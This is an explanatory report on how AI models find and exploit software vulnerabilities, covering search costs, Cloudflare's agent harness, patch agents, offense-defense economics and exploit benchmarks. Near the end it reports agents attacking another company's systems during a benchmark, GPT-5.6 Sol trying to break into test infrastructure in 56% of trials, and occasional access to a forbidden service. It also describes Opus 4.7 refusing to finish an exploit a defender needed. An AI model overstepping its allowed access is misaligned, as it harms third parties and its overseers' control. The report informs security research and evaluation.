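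The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search. A $50 budget would have covered two or three average runs, which would almost certainly have missed the flaw. In FFmpeg, several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000. These sums appear to cover only the model's work, not the time people spent checking its reports.

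Provos paid about $30 per investigation with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. His figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because each of his investigations covers a whole codebase, while each Anthropic run focuses on one file.

### Cloudflare's eight stages

Cloudflare began by pointing a general coding agent at a repository and asking it to find vulnerabilities. The agent found some but left most of the code unexamined. According to Cloudflare, one session on a repository of 100,000 lines can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places worth examining. By then the agent has filled its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The software condenses the earlier material to make room, and findings may get lost. Cloudflare therefore built a harness that gives many agents narrow tasks:

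| Stage | What happens | Cloudflare's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Agents map the code, including the points where outsiders' data enters, and draw up tasks | Later agents share the same background and wander less |
| Hunt | About fifty agents at a time each look for one kind of attack in one area, and test their ideas by running code | Many narrow tasks work better than one exhaustive search |
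| Validate | A separate agent tries to disprove each finding | It catches errors that the first agent misses in its own work |
| Gapfill | The harness sends agents back to areas that earlier agents covered only lightly | Models drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked |
| Dedupe | The harness merges findings with the same cause | Duplicates would swell the queue |
| Trace | For a flaw in shared code, agents check whether an outsider's input can reach it in each product | A flaw matters more if attackers can reach it |
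| Feedback | Flaws that outsiders can reach become new tasks in the affected products | The search improves as it runs |
| Report | An agent writes up each finding in a fixed format | People can search and sort the results |

The agent in the Validate stage has a different prompt from the hunter and cannot submit findings of its own. Cloudflare found that setting two agents against each other worked far better than telling one to be careful. It considers Trace, which checks whether an outsider can reach the flaw, the most important stage. A library may contain a real flaw that no outsider can reach, because every product that uses the library filters its input first. Anthropic's simpler harness has no separate stage for this check. Cloudflare gives no figures for how much each stage contributes, so these judgments rest on its engineers' experience.

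### What comparisons of harnesses show

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on about 150 files from one real product. The product's flaws were not public, so the models could not recall them from published reports. The agents only read the code. Each model then reviewed its own findings, a model from another developer reviewed what was left, and proofs were attempted in a later stage.

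Over two runs each, the 24 combinations found 265 different vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of them, or 60%, and 38 turned up in only one combination. A single run found on average between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. Running a search again, or adding a second model, therefore finds flaws that a single search misses. The models also discarded about one in ten real findings when they reviewed their own work. They kept 3,979 and discarded 455, counting each flaw once for every run that found it.

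Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave four models different amounts of help. The table shows the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run. A call graph shows which parts of a program call which others.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
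| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The study mainly compares the short prompt with the full package in the last column. With findings weighted by severity, the package helps the weakest model most, by 86%, and GPT-5.5 by only 2%. However, most of the improvement came from the detailed prompt, as the middle column shows. Adding the call graph helped only Gemma and left the other three models with fewer findings.

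Cheap models also did well. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 105 vulnerabilities per run for 11 cents each, while GPT-5.6 Sol found 95 for 87 cents each, not counting the cost of the later reviews. But the study covered one product, with two runs per setting, and did not include Mythos Preview or Astra. The product's maintainers might also consider some of the 265 flaws acceptable risks.

People can also automate the design of the harness. *MetaVul* (2026) presents a system that repeatedly revises a harness using the logs and scores of earlier versions. The revised harnesses made models up to 25.8 percentage points better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code on examples held back for testing. Some of the improvement carried over to models that the system had not used while revising the harness.

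A good harness therefore makes cheaper models more useful, but how far it can replace a better model is less clear. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reports that all eight models AISLE tested, including a very small one, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, though AISLE had already isolated the relevant code for them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received hints about what to look for. They were recognising a flaw that someone else had located, while Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files.

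Other tests partly support that objection. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran two small open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. The flaw turned up only on a second attempt, among many false alarms. Results on the OpenBSD flaw varied widely even when models had help. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced it in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, while a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, labelled the code "robust". But Provos reports that his harness, running the open-weight model GLM 5.1, found a previously unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years. Small models still struggle to search without help, but finding vulnerabilities does not require a restricted model such as Mythos Preview.

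### Why an exploit takes further skill

An attacker who can crash a program still has to get past defences designed to stop a bug from giving them control of the machine. For example, Linux places its core code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. They often need a second flaw that reveals the positions.

Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits that each combined two to four flaws to give a user with a limited account full control of the machine. It also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Models differ more in building exploits than in finding flaws. Cloudflare's engineers saw other leading models find many of the same bugs but stop without combining them, and Opus 4.6 almost never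 produced working exploits in Anthropic's tests.

Trying to write an exploit can also show defenders how serious a flaw is. Reading FreeBSD's code suggested that a standard defence would block attacks on the flaw that AISLE later used in its test. Mythos Preview's attempt to exploit it showed that the defence did not cover that part of the code and that an outsider could take over the server. A failed attempt is less informative. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that a team that keeps only the flaws its model can exploit will discard real ones. These would include the network flaws in Linux, which a better model might yet exploit.

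Safeguards can hinder defenders who are trying to prove a vulnerability. Provos wanted an exploit to establish how serious the eighteen-year-old flaw was, but Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused to complete one. The model had already shown that an attacker could get past one of the system's main defences, which was enough for Provos to rate the flaw as high severity.

### How an agent writes and checks a patch

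Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities, begins by looking for the root cause with a debugger and a code search tool (Popa and Flynn, *Introducing CodeMender*, 2025). A program often crashes somewhere other than where the mistake is. In one of their examples, the crash report showed the program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the cause was an error in how it kept track of nested elements while reading a file. Adding a check at the point of the crash might have hidden the symptom without fixing the error.

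CodeMender then writes a patch and tests it in several ways. Fuzzing looks for inputs that still cause a crash. Differential testing gives the old and new versions the same inputs and compares the results. SMT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, can examine cases that no test covers. They suit problems like the one in OpenBSD, where two conditions seem incompatible. A separate agent compares the old and new code for unwanted changes, and CodeMender revises the patch if it finds any. By October 2025, CodeMender had provided 72 fixes to open-source projects, all reviewed by people first.

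CodeMender can also guard against a whole class of flaws. It annotated parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers had once used to break into iPhones, so that the compiler inserts checks on memory use. Popa and Flynn say these checks would have made that flaw, and most others of the same kind in the annotated code, impossible to exploit.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of a crash and CodeMender returns a patch. The patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functionality tests, and Google's engineers review it during the trial period. The service covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, where a crash provides a clear test of the repair. The commercial version covers more languages and kinds of flaw. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*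 explains that CodeMender tries to exploit a suspected flaw before fixing it, to reduce false alarms.

Showing that a patch stops one attack is easier than showing that it leaves everything else working. Cloudflare let a model write its own patches and found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. A project's tests catch such damage only if someone has written a test for the behaviour that changed, and running the full set can take a day. Cloudflare warns that teams which skip those tests to release a patch within hours may introduce a worse bug than the one they fixed.

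## Arguments about whether attackers or defenders gain

Attackers and defenders both find more flaws when searching is easier. Which side gains depends on how many flaws there are, how often both sides find the same ones, and how many of them defenders repair. Security researchers were arguing about these questions two decades before language models could find flaws.

### Whether searching uses up the flaws

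The security writer Bruce Schneier has asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Fixing one leaves attackers noticeably less to find if a program has few, but makes little difference if it has a great many.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2005, doubted that finding flaws did measurable good. Suppose someone finds a flaw and has to choose between telling the vendor and staying quiet. Telling the vendor leads to a patch, and attackers then use the published flaw against people who have not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. Staying quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, which cost C_priv, and then the same public ones. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

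p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if secret attacks do half as much harm as public ones, p has to be more than two-thirds.

Rescorla estimated p from a US government database of vulnerabilities. If searching uses up flaws, people should find fewer and fewer in any one version of a program. He saw no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also worked out when 1,391 flaws had entered the code. Among those from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. A curve fitted to all the data, which he expected to exaggerate the decline, implies that finders need about 2.8 years to discover half the flaws. (He gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.)

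He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort. However, the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look, and he had no separate measure of their effort. He also limited his argument to routine disclosures and accepted that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

Ozment and Schechter soon found evidence to the contrary in *Milk or Wine*, a study of fifteen versions of OpenBSD over 7.5 years. About 61% of the code had not changed since the first version they studied, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in that version. There was strong statistical evidence that reports declined, although Ozment added a note to an earlier paper of his saying that the decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended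 the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became more secure, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

A decline in reports does not prove that few flaws remain. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, dates the faulty TCP code he added to OpenBSD to November 1998, so the flaw was present for nearly all of both study periods and nobody reported it. A search can run out of flaws that its methods can find while others remain. Alex Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, recalls a similar surprise when fuzzers began tracking which parts of a program each input reached. Almost any code that read structured files then turned out to have a fair number of vulnerabilities. AI has probably increased the number of findable flaws again, and nobody yet knows by how much.

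### How often two people find the same flaw

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. They studied about 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, the share rediscovered was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter did so for a decade or longer and another quarter for less than 18 months.

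These rates are probably too low. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* counts a collision only when someone else independently finds the flaw and it becomes public, so it misses cases where two governments secretly hold the same flaw. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody could know the true rate without seeing every group's zero-days, and the think tank BASIC also considers 5.7% too low. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) adds that when a model finds a twenty-year-old bug, attackers may have known about it for years, because the bug's age shows only that nobody had fixed it publicly.

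Rescorla's argument also depends on rediscovery being rare. He assumed that researchers find flaws in random order and so seldom find the same ones. A critic replied on a mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) conceded that the question was open and needed more study.

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw private until it is patched, which relies on other people rarely finding the same flaw. But when rediscovery is rare, a patch seldom removes a flaw that attackers already have. If AI makes rediscovery more common, as the three reports of one PHP flaw may suggest, each patch is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have, but keeping the flaw private until then is riskier. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains open-source software, explains that maintainers gave security reports special attention because the reporter offered rare insight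 and kept the flaw secret. He thinks neither reason still holds.

### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. At first this helps attackers, because when each side has found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, and most of the attacker's are still usable. But the number of flaws is limited. Once defenders have found most of them, few remain that only the attacker could know about, so further effort by both sides helps defenders.

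In their model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice someone also has to repair it. The toy model below adds this step, with invented numbers that are only an illustration. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds a share a of them, the defender finds a share d, and the defender repairs a share f of what it finds. If the two searches are independent, the defender has found and repaired a share d × f of the attacker's flaws, so the attacker still holds

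N × a × (1 − d × f)

open flaws. If the defender instead finds every flaw that the attacker finds, d drops out and the attacker holds N × a × (1 − f). The table shows both cases for N = 1,000.

| Situation | a | d | f | Open flaws, independent searches | Open flaws, defender finds all the attacker's flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little searching, most finds repaired | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20 | 2 |
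| Much searching, few finds repaired | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 438 | 375 |
| Much searching, most finds repaired | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 275 | 50 |
| Defender searches more and repairs nearly everything | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49 | 25 |

Finding the same flaws as an attacker helps defenders a lot when they repair most of what they find. When they repair only a quarter, it helps little, because most of the flaws the attacker found remain unfixed.

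The repair share, f, also determines whether Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point ever comes. If both sides independently find the same share x of the flaws, the attacker holds N × x × (1 − f × x) open flaws. This number peaks at x = 1/(2f), which is below 1 only if f is more than one-half. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the turning point never comes, and more searching by both sides always leaves the attacker with more open flaws. If both sides find every flaw, the attacker still holds N × (1 − f), so defenders would have to repair 98% to get back to the 20 open flaws in the first row.

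Repairing a constant share of flaws takes much more work as more are found. In the first row, the defender repairs 18 flaws. If it could still repair only 18 after finding 500, f would fall below 4% and the attacker would hold 491 open flaws. The last row requires about 900 repairs, fifty times as many as the first. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) also concludes, using a different model, that if AI multiplies discoveries, either repair capacity must grow to match or fewer findings must need action.

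The toy model assumes that all flaws are equally useful, that developers add no new ones, and that each repair reaches every machine. The last assumption makes defenders look better off than they are.

### The case for defenders

A company that sells closed software can give its AI agents the source code, while outsiders usually have only the finished program. Defenders of open-source software such as Linux and FFmpeg lack this advantage because attackers can read the same code.

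Defenders can also search new code before they release it. If an agent catches a flaw at that point, no user has to install a patch for it. But this does not help with code already in use, where the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws had remained for years.

Early access to a model gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have the same tool. Mosk (2026) tested this in the working paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, using Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mosk compared 13 participants, most of them large American technology firms, with Chinese and Russian firms that could not get the model. Relative to those firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix reported ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month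 of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by more than half because disclosures more than doubled while the number exploited stayed the same. Attackers therefore did not exploit the extra flaws. Mosk suggests that defenders found them first. Attackers might never have found some of them anyway, in which case Rescorla's doubt about the value of repairing them still applies. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose the participants, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

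A head start also ends when other developers catch up. It directly protects only those who get it, though outsiders' code may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

### The case for attackers

An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. Rescorla cites the security engineer Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers for this reason. Even the 49 open flaws in the last row of the table might be enough for an attacker.

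However, one flaw is often not enough to compromise well-protected software. Pesoli and colleagues note that a broker offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and that such prices are for reliable, exclusive attacks, not just a bug. In an Anthropic test on Firefox with some protections removed, attempts costing about $4,000 produced two crude exploits, which the browser's other defences would normally have stopped.

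Attackers also have alternatives to finding new flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon figures for 2025 in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with misused login details and 16% with phishing (tricking people through fake messages). If stolen passwords cost less than zero-days, cheaper zero-days may not lead to many more attacks. But such figures probably miss some of the most skilled attacks, which often go unnoticed.

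Each patch shows attackers where a flaw was, so doubling the number of patches doubles the number of places they can look on machines that nobody has updated. Automatic updates are the usual answer. Rescorla agreed that they reduce the harm from disclosure, but warned that a self-spreading attack soon after disclosure could still do great damage.

Attackers seem to have their most durable advantage against old devices that manufacturers no longer support. If a router's manufacturer has stopped fixing its software, every new flaw found there helps only attackers. The owner can replace the router or take it off the internet, but AI does little to make either easier.

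### Whether defenders can repair their way out

Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, as they did with fuzzers. In the toy model, this means that d and f both approach 1. Gaynor, who also works for Anthropic, thinks that fixing bugs one at a time is the wrong response, though he does not predict that attackers will win. In what he calls a "vulnpocalypse", a new technique reveals so many flaws that maintainers fall behind and burn out, and luck determines which flaws get fixed. He would rather remove whole classes of flaws, which would reduce N in the toy model.

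Gaynor's example is an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query let outsiders insert their own commands. His colleagues wrote one function that handled queries safely instead of reviewing each query. They moved every query to it and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two and prevented new ones of the same kind. Gaynor says such fixes would work for six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, including the top three.

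A team that already has more reports than it can handle may have no time for this. Gaynor accepts that some individual fixes will take longer, but argues that the team will otherwise never catch up. The program in his example suits his argument unusually well, because two kinds of flaw made up over 90% of its vulnerabilities. A mistake in the logic of one login page has no such general fix, though he thinks better tools can make similar mistakes less likely.

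Pesoli and colleagues, all affiliated with companies, look instead at the cost of each repaired flaw. They call the costs and incentives of finding and fixing bugs "bugonomics". AI greatly reduces the cost of suspecting a flaw, but the costs of confirming and repairing it fall less, and maintainers of open-source software often do that work without pay.

Anthropic reported 112 Firefox bugs after its search with Opus 4.6, and 22 of them were vulnerabilities, so there were about five reports to read for each vulnerability. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour takes between half an hour and two hours to check a report, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000. The hours and rates are assumptions, but under them checking can cost as much as the search or more. AI may also make checking and repair cheaper, which is the aim of CodeMender, so checking may not remain a bottleneck.

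### What each view predicts

Under nearly all these views, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities will rise at first, so a rise alone is weak evidence of whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The views differ on what will happen after that.

| View | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching uses up flaws, so defenders eventually gain | After an initial rise, finds decline in code that nobody has changed | Each new model finds as many serious flaws in that code as the last |
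| Flaws are too plentiful to use up | Finds stay high and independent finders rarely report the same flaw | Finds decline although people search just as hard |
| Repair is the bottleneck | Unrepaired reports pile up and the repaired share falls | Maintainers fix many more flaws without longer delays |
| Removing classes works better than fixing single bugs | Whole kinds of flaw disappear from projects that redesign their code | The same kinds keep appearing there as often as elsewhere |
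| Patches help attackers more than users | Attacks on n-days increase and start sooner after a patch | Attacks stay level while the number of patches grows |

In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) describe another sign that flaws are running out: the time between fixes should increase as the remaining flaws become rarer and harder to fix. But longer gaps could also mean that maintainers are overloaded, and telling the two apart requires knowing how many reports are waiting.

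A decline in the number of vulnerabilities found is informative only if people are still searching as hard as before, and Rescorla had no measure of search effort. AI searches could provide one, because a developer can record how many times it ran a model and what the runs cost. Pesoli and colleagues recommend publishing these figures, including failed runs, along with the numbers of reports submitted and accepted, and the hours maintainers spent reviewing them.

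## Benchmarks of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

A fair comparison of two models requires giving both the same software and the same amount of effort. A benchmark does this with a fixed set of tasks. The people who build it usually know where the flaws are, so a program can check many of the answers automatically. Four prominent benchmarks set quite different tasks:

| Benchmark | Built by | What the AI system gets | What counts as success |
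|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA, the US military's research agency | Open-source projects with planted flaws | Proving that a planted flaw exists, and repairing it |
| CyberGym | Researchers at UC Berkeley | A program's code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program |
| ExploitBench | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd | A known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixed it | Any of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code |
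| ExploitGym | UC Berkeley and three other research institutions | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Running code on the target without permission and retrieving a secret text |

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

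Because the organisers planted the flaws, they knew what each system had missed, and no system could have read about them beforehand. But invented flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Unlike the other three benchmarks, the challenge also scored repairs. The $152 is the cost per task, whether or not the task produced a finding, so it can't be compared with the $330 to $560 per finding in Anthropic's OpenBSD search. The results predate Mythos Preview and Astra.

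### CyberGym and saturation

CyberGym uses 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The best agent in the original tests succeeded on about 20% of them, as Lee and Brumley note in *ExploitBench* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals, scored 85.6%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

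A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve most of its tasks, so it no longer distinguishes well between them. GPT-5.5 Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by less than four percentage points on CyberGym but by more than 13 on ExploitGym, where both had more room to improve.

CyberGym also stops at the crash, which Lee and Brumley consider a low bar because a fuzzer can crash a program too.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and open-source projects

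Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working exploits by repeating an earlier test, which uses flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of registers, the small stores of data that a processor works on directly, but did not complete an exploit.

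The difference is far too large to be luck. However, some of the 181 successful attempts must have used the same flaw, because Anthropic had reported only 112 bugs from its Firefox search. The exploits also ran in a JavaScript shell, which is Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser and its defences.

In another test, the model has to find the flaw itself. Anthropic runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a test can feed data into the code. Anthropic rates the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over which instructions the program runs. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

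Mild crashes therefore roughly doubled, while the most serious kind went from none to ten. All ten targets were fully patched, so Mythos Preview could not have relied on flaws that maintainers had already fixed. It caused no crash at more than 90% of the entry points, and nobody knows how many of those lead to flaws it missed.

### ExploitBench

V8 runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for programs in web pages. Its own sandbox walls off the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in V8 must also escape the sandbox to reach the rest of the program's memory. Lee and Brumley left the sandbox and V8's other standard defences switched on.

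The benchmark uses 41 known V8 flaws. For each one, the agent gets the source code, working copies of V8, a short description and the patch. It can experiment freely and submit any number of attempts within 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. A program checks each of the 16 steps. The table groups the steps into stages and shows the number of flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

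| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 6 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where it is | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose which instruction runs next | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
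| Run arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost every model reaches the faulty code because the patch shows where it is. The sandbox stops nearly every model other than Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. More turns probably wouldn't have helped the others much, since many of their runs stalled well before the limit.

The eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested did best on WebAssembly flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another. An agent can trace such a flaw from beginning to end within a fairly small part of the code. The public models had much more trouble with flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript while it runs, because those flaws may appear only after several rounds of optimisation. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for both kinds of flaw.

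A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw the model fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. The model's costs exclude the researchers' work, but they suggest that writing exploits for known browser flaws was already becoming cheap in May 2026.

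The harness mattered less than the model. With Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code on one flaw, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. Lee and Brumley also sent the models reminders to submit their work and keep going. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini did so on only 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview fully exploited 16 flaws with reminders and 18 without. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sets of runs and counts 21 different flaws.

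### Astra's perfect score and contamination

In September 2026, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published these results, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The announcement does not give the harness, the number of attempts or the turn limit, so the score may not be directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41.

OpenAI was worried about contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers to a test during training. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are explanations of how to exploit some of them. A model trained on those explanations might do well partly from memory.

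Lee and Brumley also could not rule out that the models they tested were recalling published exploits. Their checker rearranges V8's memory in each round, so an agent can't pass by copying an address from a published exploit. In the main runs, agents submitted 429 programs with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit. An agent could still pass by using a method it recalled. But recall can't explain every result. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public description of the technique.

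To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra ran arbitrary code much more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens, the units of text a model produces. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, puts Astra's success rate at 39.0%.

Contamination could explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra used two zero-days during this test, which suggests that the known flaw was not always enough. The scoring may also differ. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the figure is presumably an average over repeated attempts, and Astra may have exploited more than eight of the flaws at least once.

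Even without contamination, a perfect score on ExploitBench would not show that a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the threshold requires finding zero-days and ExploitBench gives the agent both the flaw and the patch. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been given is unlikely to find and exploit one on its own.

SCONE-bench, a test by Anthropic and its research partners, also uses only recent flaws. The model has to find a flaw in each of a set of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money, and steal the funds in a simulation. The latest version has 12 contracts whose flaws became public after the training data of every tested model ended. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Most of that lead came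 from contracts that other models failed to exploit. In such a small set, one valuable contract can greatly change the result.

### ExploitGym and the effect of test conditions

ExploitGym is larger and more varied, with 898 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent usually has two hours. Another language model checks that the agent used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. The standard setting switches off defences such as the V8 sandbox, which stopped most models in ExploitBench.

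In the first results, from May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%) and Opus 4.6 solved 15. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret text in 226 tasks, including those where it exploited a flaw other than the specified one. The count of 157 understates the danger to these targets, because an attacker can use any flaw that works, but it better measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

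OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for security research on 5 November 2026. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The table compares these figures with others that OpenAI's models have received:

| Model | ExploitGym score | Where the score appeared |
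|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | First results, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | OpenAI's figures in Neowin, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | 39.5% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | noze |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | Help Net Security, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | The same |

These scores were probably measured under different conditions. GPT-5.5's score doubled between May and June, and GPT-5.5 Cyber's June score is higher than its successor's November score. A change in the time limit, the defences or the harness seems at least as likely to explain the lower score as a weaker model. OpenAI published the scores for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Cyber together, so comparing those two is safer than comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Mythos Preview, which scored 17%.

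A fixed time limit also favours faster models. Lee and Brumley point out that within ExploitGym's two hours, some models took about eight times as many turns as others. ExploitBench limits turns instead, which is fairer to slow models but does not account for the advantage that speed gives an attacker.

Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because it has more defences switched on, yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Contamination and the time limit may explain some of this difference, and some of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit fully.

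OpenAI later used ExploitGym to test whether models stay within their task, after its agents attacked another company's systems while working on the benchmark. It took the hardest tasks and gave the model a chance to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a similar test with no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden service alone 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber's failure rate of 0.07%, or about one test in 1,400, could still matter for a model that many people use for long tasks.

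### Missed flaws and false alarms on web applications

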